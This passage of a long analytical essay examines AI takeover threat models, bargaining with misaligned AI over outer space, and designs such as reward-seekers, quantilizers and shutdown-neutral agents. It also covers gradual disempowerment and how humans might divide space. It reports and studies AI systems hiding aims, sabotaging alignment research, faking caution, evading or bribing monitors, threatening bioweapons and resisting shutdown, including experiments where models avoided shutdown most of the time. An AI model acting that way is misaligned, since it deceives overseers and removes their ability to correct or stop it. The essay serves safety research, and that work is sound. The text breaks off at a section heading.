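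Redwood Research also describes how developers could measure what would satisfy a system. They would look for a guaranteed reward that the system valued about as highly as a 99% chance of getting whatever it wanted most among things that take few resources to provide. If all its unwanted motives could be satisfied with so few resources, the system should not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success was more than 99% of the probability it assigned to the developers keeping their promise. A system that was 80% confident in that promise would need more than about a 79% chance of success. In Veld's scenario, where a takeover has a 10% chance of success, even systems that quite distrusted the developers would not attempt one.

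There are good reasons to doubt that it will be so easy. A system driven mostly by its score might also have a small desire for long-term power, which would have more influence over its behavior once the developers had satisfied its desire for a high score. It is also hard to discover which wants a system has that take few resources to satisfy. When a writer at Redwood Research tried a rough version of the test on Claude Opus 4.6, with offers including a $50 donation to charity, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts and refused to choose in the other.

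Some modest-sounding wants are hard to satisfy. Redwood Research counts wishes about distant places and times among the hard ones, since developers have little control over what happens there. By this standard, a system that wanted one small monument in another galaxy would be harder to satisfy than one that wanted a perfect score every day.

### Training an appetite

Current models are only slightly cautious with money. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a small gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and about 15% when the average was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at the highest stakes. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The larger models may have learned this pattern from human writing, since people also become more cautious as the stakes rise.

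This much caution would hardly change Veld's bargain. Suppose the largest gamble was a coin toss between nothing and $20 million, and a model would take $8.5 million instead. Preferences of the form *x*ᵃ fit this choice if *a* is about 0.8. A system with those preferences and a 10% chance of takeover would still require about 6% of space. It would accept less if its caution kept growing with the stakes, but nobody has measured whether it does.

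Researchers also disagree about how fixed such attitudes are. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models' decisions in steering a drone through uncertain winds and in managing investments, and describes some models' risk attitudes as stable and measurable. But if a model's caution depends on the stakes, a test with small sums can't establish how it would act with large ones.

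Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train the preferences that Forethought recommends into four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote short descriptions of a cautious character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to behave as if it always had the description in front of it. They trained the models on open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or responding to an emergency, and reserved choices between two gambles with stated odds for testing.

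All four models became more cautious, but the Gemma models took on the new character much more fully than the Qwen models. The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work or replacing numbers with words like "likely". The best Qwen versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question. Direct training worked as well or better for the Gemma models. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good bets.

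As a side effect, the training increased the preference for immediate rewards in all four models, which matters for forecasts about space. If that held in more advanced systems, the training would weaken two of the four claims by making both large quantities and late rewards less attractive.

These models were answering questions about imaginary bank accounts, which is very different from having a real chance to take over the world. Dhoot and colleagues cite Zhang and co-authors, who found that caution learned with small sums carried over only partly to enormous ones. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but it admits that a huge gap would remain. It also warns that a system that already wanted vast resources could fake caution in training and rebel later.

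Caution may still be easier to train than good values, because developers can calculate exactly which gamble a cautious system should choose but often can't tell whether a long piece of research was honest. They could also tolerate a wider range of mistakes in a system's goals. A system that wanted paperclips instead of what its developers wanted would be safe to bargain with, as long as it was cautious enough about the resources for making them. If gathering resources is as useful in training as Kokotajlo thinks, limiting the drive to gather them may be more realistic than preventing it.

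### When enough does not feel safe

A system that wants only a small research station might still try to take over to make sure it keeps the station. This is close to Bostrom's argument about the system that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

Suppose that, under a deal, there is a 1% chance each year that humans or a rival AI will destroy the station, so that it lasts about 100 years on average. If the system cares equally about each of the next 10,000 years, a 10% chance of permanent control is worth 1,000 years to it, so it should attempt a takeover. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, the station would last an average of about 6,300 of those years, and the system should accept the deal.

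The first two of the four claims therefore interact. The further ahead a system plans, the less it can tolerate a small yearly risk, even if it never wants more than one station. A system that cared mainly about the next 20 years would accept the deal in either case.

A station's owner might also want defences, and how much it needed would depend on how strong everyone else was. If humans held the other 99.9% of space and nobody enforced the agreement, a system with very modest wants might ask for half of space just to protect itself. If it trusted an enforcer like Consensus-1, it might be content with its station. A forecaster who gives AI systems small appetites must therefore also decide how secure they feel, because insecurity could lead to the same division of space.

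A cautious system might want control of the world to rule out disasters. Forethought replies that it could instead use its pay to secure a little of what it wants before any disaster happens. The system might also want control to shield its projects from unpredictable events, but Forethought argues that slightly higher pay should outweigh the benefit of extra control. Both replies are convincing for a system that can quickly spend its pay on something it values. They are less convincing for a system that wants one thing to last for thousands of years, because money spent today would not protect it for that long.

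### Whether AI systems would spare people

AI systems could take over without killing everyone. On the podcast AXRP, Lifland put the probability that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said that many of *AI 2027*'s authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. So they thought a takeover that left some people alive was about as likely as one that killed everyone.

Lifland's main reason is that sparing people would slow the growth of industry only slightly, and AI systems could move everyone to Antarctica if they needed the rest of the planet. Even a very slight concern for humans would therefore be enough for AI systems to spare them. He also mentions acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without ever being able to communicate, because each expects the other to reason in the same way. An AI system might spare humans because it thought that aliens somewhere cared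 about them and would do something it valued in return.

Suppose that an AI system has linear preferences, that everything within reach is worth 1 to it, and that it also places a small value *v* on human survival. If it had to give up one star system out of 100 billion to leave people alone, any *v* above one hundred-billionth would be enough. But leaving people alive may also put its control at risk. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of ever taking back control, *v* would have to be above one-millionth, which is 100,000 times larger. Any delay to the system's expansion would raise the minimum *v* further.

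Sparing people would take few resources, but that protects them only if the system places some value on their survival. Agent-4 cares about people about as much as people care about insects, and even that might not save them, since people who would rather not harm insects still build roads through their habitats. Killing people also becomes easier as the difference in power grows. Goldstein leaves vastly superior AI systems out of his bargaining model for this reason, comparing humans in that position to ants whose nest someone steps on.

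Slight concern for people would also protect them much less during a takeover than after one. In the race ending, nobody can resist Consensus-1 by 2030, so it would give up little by sparing them. In Veld's story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in a much weaker position in 2027, and they threaten to use biological weapons. If killing most people raised their chance of takeover from 10% to 15%, only a *v* above 0.05 would stop them, whereas a much smaller *v* could be enough to prevent a massacre in 2030.

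If AI systems care only slightly about humans, survival might not be worth much to the survivors. Lifland suggests that AI systems could find human bodies a nuisance or a small risk, and kill people after scanning their brains. Doing this, or keeping a small population in captivity, could satisfy a system's slight concern without giving people anything they would choose.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised another reason for hope, which he credited to an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. If many AI systems trade with one another and each expects stronger systems to come later, they may all want to uphold property rights, including those of humans who are no longer useful. A system that robbed weaker parties would set a precedent for stronger systems to rob it later. Lifland was doubtful. He thinks intelligence has limits, so some systems could expect never to face a stronger one. He also thinks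 that in a fast takeoff, a few governments, companies or AI systems might settle who controls the future before such a market formed.

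## AI systems that do not pursue long-run outcomes

An AI system has little reason to bargain or fight over the distant future if it doesn't care about it, and even one that does care may have principles against taking control. Agent-4 cares about the long run and has no such principles, which explains three decisions in *AI 2027*: it hides its aims from OpenBrain, it plans to make its successor serve it, and that successor seeks control of the world. Other kinds of system would often decide differently:

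| System | How it chooses | Does it hide its aims? | Does it shape its successor? | Does it seek control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Does whatever scores highest on the current task | Only if that raises its score | No | Only if it can succeed before the task ends |
| Principled | Rules out forbidden actions, then picks the most useful one left | No, if it is honest | Only as its developers ask | No, if its principles cover every route |
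| Contextual | Pursues a different goal in each kind of situation | In some situations | Depends on its goal during AI research | Only if one goal stays active long enough |
| Quantilizer | Picks at random from the better plans a person might use | Rarely, if people rarely would | Rarely, if people rarely would | Rarely, if people rarely would |
| Neutral about shutdown | Ignores its influence over when it will be shut down | Not to avoid shutdown | Possibly | Possibly, but people can still switch it off |
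| Inconsistent | Differently from one attempt to the next | Not reliably | Not reliably | It might start but would probably not finish |

### Reward-seekers

A reward-seeker usually cares about its score for the current episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If a system checks its own work and developers score the check separately, the work and the check are two episodes. If developers give one score for the combined results of many sessions, all those sessions are one episode.

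A reward-seeker in Agent-4's position would have no reason to make the next model loyal to it, because any benefit would come after its episode had ended. It would also report another copy of itself for cheating if doing so raised its own score. Developers might get it to reveal that it is a reward-seeker by honestly offering it control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A system with long-term plans would probably decline to avoid suspicion, but a reward-seeker that believed the offer would give itself the maximum score.

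A reward-seeker could still do serious damage to alignment research. Redwood Research points out that this research is hard to check, so a reward-seeker would concentrate on making its work look good. Research on making AI more capable is easier to check, because developers can run an experiment and see whether performance improves. OpenBrain could therefore end up with a very capable and badly aligned successor, even if the system that built it had no interest in the successor's goals.

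Whether a reward-seeker would attempt a takeover depends on the length of its episode. It probably couldn't take over the world in the time it takes to write one piece of software, but it might if it treated several years of running a company as one episode. Suppose it expects a score of 95 out of 100 for cooperating, and that seizing the computer that records its score would give it 100 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. Even then, it would need to hold the computer only until the episode ended, so it would have no use for resources as distant as another galaxy.

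Redwood Research also describes a related but more dangerous kind of AI, the influence-seeker, which wants its own way of thinking to keep shaping what AI systems do. It would give up reward to remain in use, and might hide another copy's misconduct so that developers don't withdraw the whole model. Developers could create influence-seekers by accident if they kept training against the reward-seekers they caught.

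Reward-seekers' motives could also change after training, because a system in use may have no score to pursue and would have to find another goal. If one copy settled on an ambitious goal, it could spread that goal to other copies through shared files or memory. Copies that cared only about their current task would have little reason to resist, since they had no long-term influence to protect. Redwood Research compares this to the spread of a stray character trait in the chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

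Developers can make this less likely by limiting communication between copies, checking their motives while they are in use, and giving them small tasks. A reward-seeker also makes a fairly good monitor of its own copies, since it gains nothing by protecting them. But a capable enough copy could hide its attack from the monitor or promise the monitor a reward for staying silent. Redwood Research expects these safeguards to become unreliable as systems improve, and thinks there is a high risk that a reward-seeker would take over if it could easily do so.

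### Systems bound by principles

Kokotajlo suggests that a company with a humanitarian mission often discards the options that clearly conflict with its mission, then chooses the most profitable of the rest. A principled AI system would choose in much the same way, with rules such as honesty in place of the mission. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers try to teach their models such rules through a Spec.

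One of Kokotajlo's examples of a principle is hypothetical approval, meaning that someone would have approved of an action if they had fully understood the situation. Unlike honesty, this principle would rule out an openly declared takeover. It is less helpful for actions in distant space, because people may have no settled view for the system to predict.

A system can act on a principle while still wanting what it gives up. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of his dog, who finds something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep working but still shut down on request, either because it respects the person asking or because an urgent request suggests that carrying on would cause harm.

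Thorstad also discusses the shutdown experiment with maths problems, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. No serious harm was at stake, so the experiment is little evidence of what the models would do in an emergency. It suggests that similar models can differ greatly in how well they follow the same rule.

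The main doubt about principles is whether training can make them reliable. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to teach because it depends on complicated human preferences. The system would have to learn, for example, that manipulating its user to stay in use counts as resisting shutdown but satisfying the user doesn't. Training might teach a slightly different rule, and developers might not notice. A system could also follow its rules itself but design a successor that breaks them, since a rule against lying doesn't obviously forbid designing another system that lies.

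Thorstad replies, as he does about alignment in general, that imperfect training need not lead to catastrophe. He also expects principles to carry over to new situations, because models learn general concepts such as theft. For example, someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Developers could also extend a system's rules to whatever it builds, though hypothetical approval would cover this without a separate rule.

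The objection from competition is harder to answer. A company whose AI stops to check its actions against its principles may finish less work than a rival whose AI does not, and could be tempted to weaken those principles. But customers have reason to avoid a system that might lie to them or break into their accounts.

### Different goals in different situations

Kokotajlo imagines someone who volunteers for an activist group and also has an ordinary job. In each setting, she wants what the people around her want. She may not notice that she could help the activists with very little harm to her employer, because she doesn't think about politics at work.

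An AI system whose goals change with context would struggle to carry out Agent-4's plan, which requires it to sabotage research, pass tests and reassure its overseers for weeks in pursuit of one goal. Such a system might sabotage an experiment while pursuing more computing power, then admit it when an overseer's question made it act as an honest assistant.

The danger is greatest while such a system is designing its successor. Whatever goal is active then could become the successor's only goal, even if the original system pursued it for just a few hours a day. A drive for power that appeared only during AI research could therefore become permanent. But to make its current goal permanent deliberately, the system would have to foresee that it would want other things later and try to stop its later self from pursuing them. Kokotajlo's activist doesn't plan across her two lives like this, and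 an AI system might not either.

A negotiation over outer space would be unlike any situation in the system's training, so even small differences in context could affect its choices. For example, two copies might disagree about what to do with a galaxy because one had just been working on accounts and the other on weapons research.

### Limited optimisation and limited tasks

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a way to build a useful agent that doesn't look for the best possible plan. MIRI illustrated the problem with a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with the plans that some fairly safe source, such as a human trader, might use, and how likely the source would be to use each one. It ranks the plans by expected result,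 keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability. This limits how likely it is to choose any plan *a*:

P(*a*) ≤ P₀(*a*) / *q*

where P₀(*a*) is the probability that the original source would choose the plan. If one trader in a million would deliberately crash the market, a quantilizer that keeps the best 1% of plans will do so with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The same limit applies to deceiving developers, corrupting a successor or seizing power, so a quantilizer would rarely do these things if people in its position rarely did.

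The limit weakens when a quantilizer makes many choices. If it took a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times, it would have about a 63% chance of doing the harmful thing at least once. Its designers could avoid this by having it choose one long plan instead of many short ones, but they would then need to know which long plans people tend to use. Competition is another problem, because a company could get better results by making *q* smaller. If *q* were one in a million, the limit would no longer rule out even the trader's crash.

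A quantilizer might also choose to build an ordinary maximiser. The limit on its choices applies to this plan too, but would offer little protection if the quantilizer drew its plans from programmers, who often build optimising software. Its designers would have to exclude such plans or have it draw from a safer source.

Companies can also limit the task instead of the method. Redwood Research suggests splitting a large job, like advancing the frontier of AI, into many small ones, such as improving one stage of training with a small part of the budget. A system that cared only about its own job would then have little to gain from a takeover. But the systems would coordinate less well, as often happens between departments in a large bureaucracy, and a company racing its competitors might give one system the whole job.

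### Systems that do not care when they are shut down

Thornley proposes training systems to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length. Such a system might prefer making ten paperclips before a shutdown tonight to making nine. But it would have no preference between a life that ends tonight and one that ends next year, however many paperclips it made in each, meaning that it would choose between them at random.

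From this and several other conditions, he derives a rule that he calls Neutrality: the system never pays a cost just to change the probabilities of being shut down at different times. Suppose that a system expects these results from allowing or resisting shutdown:

| | Shutdown tonight | Shutdown next year | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 paperclips (90% likely) | 600 paperclips (10% likely) | 69 |
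| Resist shutdown | 9 paperclips (10% likely) | 599 paperclips (90% likely) | 540 |

An ordinary maximiser would resist shutdown, because it would make far more paperclips on average by doing so. Thornley's system compares the options separately for each possible shutdown day. Whichever day the shutdown comes, the system makes one fewer paperclip if it resists, so it allows the shutdown.

This would remove one reason for Agent-4 to hide its aims, but the system could still lie to get more steel, and it could still aim to acquire every star. Thornley's example of a misaligned system cares only about paperclips, and he claims that people could switch off even this one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a system like this might build factories across the Earth until someone stopped it. To do that, people would have to notice in time and still be alive and able to act. Thornley recommends having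 several ways to shut a system down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

One argument that such a system would change itself is that its unusual preferences could lead it to make bad trades. Thornley compares them to having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while preferring mint with chips to plain mint. Someone with these preferences might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. A system that foresaw such losses might give itself ordinary preferences, including one about when it is shut down. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing plain mint because it had already given up mint with chips. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems supporting the view that systems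 like this can avoid such losses.

The system might also build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley thinks it would usually make exact copies of itself instead, because if it built a different system, it would have to align that system with its own goals. Exact copies would share its indifference to shutdown. This argument is less reassuring for a system like Agent-4, whose job is to design new AI systems.

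Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave as Thornley proposes, in a game where they collect coins on a grid. They gave the agents less reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. In an example Thorstad gives, the game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent always presses the button. An agent trained with the reduced rewards presses it only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, because the agent would still press the button only half the time if a longer game offered a thousand coins.

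The loss is smaller if people decide how long a system runs, since the system can still plan well within that time. Thornley shows that, with a few more conditions, it would pass up $1 for its user today to earn $3 later. It would ignore only the benefit of running for longer.

### Systems too inconsistent to follow a plan

Inconsistency can also stop a system from carrying out a long plan, whatever its goals. If a takeover needed 100 steps and the system had a 98% chance of getting each one right, it would have only about a 13% chance of completing them all. It might lie to its developers one day and tell them everything the next, or give its successor conflicting instructions. An inconsistent system could still cause a disaster that took only one action, such as shutting down a power grid.

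Companies have strong reasons to make their systems more consistent, because customers want systems that can finish long tasks. Companies can also combine several copies of a system. If each of five copies makes a mistake 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. The group could then follow a plan that no single copy could.

Voting among copies of an AI system makes its behavior more consistent, but that doesn't by itself give the system a long-run goal. Voting removes mistakes that only a few copies make and keeps whatever most of them agree on. If most copies would finish the task and stop, the group will do that more reliably than a single copy.

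### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, government and other important systems, eventually causing an existential catastrophe. This could happen without hostile AI or any single breakthrough, as companies and governments follow their ordinary incentives.

The process depends on institutions needing people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and workers can put pressure on it by striking. If companies replace most of their workers with AI, the government comes to depend on taxes from data centres instead, which gives it more reason to provide them with cheap electricity and less reason to fund schools. People can still vote, but they have lost some of their other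 ways to influence the government, and AI systems may now write its policies and much of the news that voters read.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI takes over so much paid work that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Every AI system involved could be honest and obedient and pursue no long-run outcomes. Principles against deception or violence would not prevent this harm, because no system would need to deceive or attack anyone.

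*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing their incomes can vote for new taxes or restrictions on AI while they still have political power. The scenarios are most convincing if people become dependent on AI before they see what they are losing, or if each country is afraid to slow down on its own.

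Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much more slowly than most forecasts of superintelligence do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society, which all happen at different speeds. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A model might pass a medical exam years before hospitals work out how to use it, train their staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

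This gives institutions time to adapt, which weakens the case for expecting either gradual disempowerment or a sudden takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually imagined, incoherent, and they expect people and advanced AI to divide the work. They still take accidents, misuse, arms races and misalignment seriously. Their main remedy is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, whatever an AI system's goals are.

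Interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* grew after GPT-5 disappointed many people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange and suggests that anyone won over by the disappointment may have misunderstood the essay's argument. The argument is mainly about how society takes up new technology, so the strength or weakness of a single model is little evidence for or against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular largely because people would like it to be true, and argues that it underestimates how much superintelligent AI could change. Slow adoption by hospitals and offices would offer less protection if AI systems could do research, run factories and build more AI systems without waiting for everyone else to adapt.

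## What people want from space, and who would decide

Scenario forecasts assume goals for people as well as for AI systems. Steven Veld treats the loss of three quarters of space as the loss of three quarters of humanity's potential, which is right only if human preferences are close to linear. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, partly with Fin Moorhouse, offers a way to test this. It gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well, a value of 1. Any other future is worth *p* if it is as good as a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

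By this measure, Veld's deal is worth 0.25 only if a guaranteed quarter of space is no better than a 25% chance of all of it and a 75% chance that humanity dies out. Anyone who agrees should rank a 26% chance of all of space, with a 74% chance of extinction, above the deal. They could still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, because the measure only compares how good the prospects are.

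### The case for wanting everything

The argument for linear preferences starts from the number of people that space could hold. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated this number for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars by his count. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

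Total utilitarianism holds that an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, so an equally happy life counts the same wherever and whenever someone lives it. A total utilitarian therefore accepts, on humanity's behalf, the first three of the four claims: long-run outcomes matter, more resources always help, and distant resources count as much as nearby ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of what was possible.

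Bostrom argues that people need not be utilitarians to agree, as long as some important part of what they value, such as friendship or the appreciation of beauty, adds up across people and doesn't lose too much value over time.

Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", refers to the value lost by settling space late. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for the value lost by never settling space or by settling it badly, which is closer to what happens in Veld's deal. Bostrom argues that failure matters far more than delay because galaxies last for billions of years. By his reasoning, cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

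A total utilitarian would also care how people used their share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best uses of a star could produce far more value than almost any other use. Using a quarter of space as well as possible would be worth 25 times as much as using all of it only 1% as well as possible.

### Health, family and a home

Most people's everyday wants are much smaller. They want good health, safety, time with their families, some respect, and a home in a place they know. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 10²² reachable stars comes to more than a trillion for each of the eight billion people alive. An equal share of the quarter that Elara-3 keeps would still give each person about 300 billion. A woman who wanted a long, healthy life in the town where she grew up would not notice the difference.

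MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and at peace within the solar system, with the natural world restored. Someone with linear preferences would much prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of this utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this preference seems fanatical. One way to avoid it is to hold that value has an upper limit and that humanity could nearly reach it using a small part of space.

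They find such limits hard to defend. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is nearly linear. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. Even then, someone who counts good and bad things separately would want almost no bad things to happen. If one star in 10²² were devoted to suffering, the future could lose more than half its value. A person with these preferences could give up most of space and lose very little, but would have strong reasons to care what Agent-4 did with it.

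MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views set a very demanding standard for the future. Their conclusion is about which moral theories hold up under scrutiny, so it gives a forecaster little reason to think that voters or presidents have linear preferences.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, gives a better reason to doubt that modest wants would stay modest. Money satisfies some wants quickly and others slowly, and as people get richer they spend more on the second kind. Suppose the value a woman gets from spending on herself grows with the logarithm of the amount, while each dollar she gives to a cause has a small, constant value to her, so small that she gives nothing until she is spending $1 million on herself. With $1 billion, she would give away 99.9% of it. If she owned a galaxy, she would devote nearly all of it to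 the cause, even though she cares about it only slightly.

Today's rich do not behave much like her. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of those earnings. They may be saving to give later, or may still have uses for the money themselves.

Some selfish wants might never level off either. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem much better off than many people with far less money, but suggests that advanced technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. Forethought adds that a person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or might collect galaxies the way others collect coins.

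This picture of ordinary preferences comes from everyday experience and philosophical argument, not from surveys of public attitudes to space settlement or very large future populations. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research in which people's willingness to pay for charitable projects often changed little with the scale of the benefit. That could mean people's preferences are satiable, or only that large numbers are hard to picture. Asking whether humanity should settle other planets would not distinguish linear preferences from satiable ones, since people with either kind could answer yes. A more useful survey would ask people to choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that ends in either filling the galaxies or extinction, and find the odds at which they switched.

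### Why status is different

What a status-seeker wants depends on what other people have, so status fits neither pattern. Forethought's example is someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. She would be satisfied with one if the rival had none, but not with a million if the rival had two million. Doubling both collections would make her no better off, while destroying her rival's would please her as much as adding to her own.

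A concern for status could make Veld's deal painless or intolerable, depending on whom people compare themselves with. If everyone's share shrinks in the same proportion, people who compare themselves only with one another keep their rank. A president who compared the United States with Deep-2 would see that Deep-2 had twice as much, and might refuse the deal even if a quarter of space was more than any American could use. Finding more galaxies would not help, because the president and Deep-2 cannot both come first, and they could settle only if each cared about being first in something different.

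### Trading galaxies

People who want different things can often do better by trading than by dividing space evenly. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines the term as an exchange after which each side thinks the world is better, or that its moral obligations are better satisfied. Forethought imagines a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

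This trade works because the majority can be satisfied with limited resources and cares about what happens nearby. Groups can also trade if they differ about when they want resources or how much risk they will accept. Two groups with linear preferences that don't care where their resources are have much less to gain from trade. They gain only if the same resources can serve both groups' values. For example, if one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create a society with plenty of both.

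Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Forethought warns that people might carry out enough such threats to destroy much of the future's value, especially if bad things matter more than good ones.

Most people lose little under Veld's deal if they have no use for distant galaxies. But the minority of people who would have filled those galaxies with happy lives lose what they wanted most. A negotiator who speaks for humanity has to decide how much that minority's wishes count.

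### An obedient AI needs someone to obey

Elara-3 and Safer-4 bargain for the people they serve, so their demands depend on who those people are. *On Owning Galaxies*, a sceptical forum post, doubts that property rights will survive superintelligence. A reply argues that they could, and expects an aligned AI to follow its Spec in the spirit its company intended. If so, the company's intentions would determine whose ownership the AI respected.

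In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has ten members. If 1% of people wanted distant galaxies for total utilitarian reasons, a committee of that size picked at random would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. Real committees are not picked at random, and the leaders of an AI company may be more likely than most people to hold such views. Either way, a few people would decide, by their own preferences, how to use 10²² stars. If everyone received an equal claim instead, the minority would start with 1% of space and could trade for more. A majority vote might serve them worse than an equal division because, as Forethought notes, a majority can ban things that it hardly cares about but a minority values highly.

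A single state could also decide. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends putting off decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. One reason it gives is that a country or company with a brief technological lead could make its advantage permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. In Veld's story, the US government keeps the division of space secret, and the rest of humanity has no say in it.

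### A plan for dividing space

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its plan for delaying superintelligence. The epilogue and a supplement on space governance consider who should own the rest of the universe, and propose giving everyone a share.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical forum post, describes the epilogue's proposal to give people claims to resources in space, which they can trade for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests releasing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on, and raises the possibility of a waiting period before people may sell. The epilogue would also give 10% to people who had behaved altruistically. The scenario forbids slavery and torture.

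The critic objects that people who were wealthy before superintelligence would buy up the claims and create a permanent underclass. Its members would be rich by today's standards, but the critic thinks they would still lose a great deal, because people with more energy could live longer. Someone with one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. People who expected to keep whatever they held when superintelligence arrived forever would also have reason to take reckless risks and to resist safety measures that delayed their gains.

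Another reader, commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's wealth at about $400 trillion, so buyers could offer at most $20,000 per galaxy, even if they spent all of it. An equal share for eight billion people would be 2.5 galaxies each, worth $50,000 at that price. The world would be much richer by 2040, but so would the people deciding whether to sell. How concentrated ownership became would depend on how much ordinary people valued their galaxies. If they valued them very little, the rich could buy them cheaply, but the sellers would also lose little that they valued.

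The critic would ban all sales, and compares the epilogue's design to the privatisation of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few owners gained control. A ban would protect people who misjudged what they were giving up. But it would also prevent trade between the common-sense majority and the total utilitarian minority, and that trade is the best hope of satisfying both. One compromise would let people sell all but their last thousand stars, which would leave each person more than a trillion to trade. That would not satisfy the critic, who sees no obvious limit to how many years a person could use.

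Other readers were uneasy about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. One defender of the plan replied that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most alternatives, and that settlers' dogmas would probably change within a few centuries. A sceptic answered that believers could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that the practice might spread as people competed to show their loyalty.

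Any division would also need an enforcer. If settlers conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman ASI", a superintelligent system that stops colonists from seizing others' resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. Each nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in its colony and inspect every departing probe. It would also block weapons that could destroy the universe, prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and enforce contracts between distant traders.

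The nightwatchman resembles Consensus-1 and has some similar dangers. Forethought accepts that bad rules could become permanent, that a flaw shared by every copy would put all the colonies at risk, and that the surveillance would have to be extensive. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only its narrow code.

Someone would still have to write the code, and even a ban on torture requires a definition of suffering that covers digital minds. One of *AI 2040*'s authors told a reader that by then people should mostly be handing such questions to AI systems, but admitted that making the systems good enough at philosophy could be very difficult. Whoever trained the systems would also have influenced their answers.

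### How human wants change the endings

The same settlement can be a disaster or a near-perfect result, depending on what people want:

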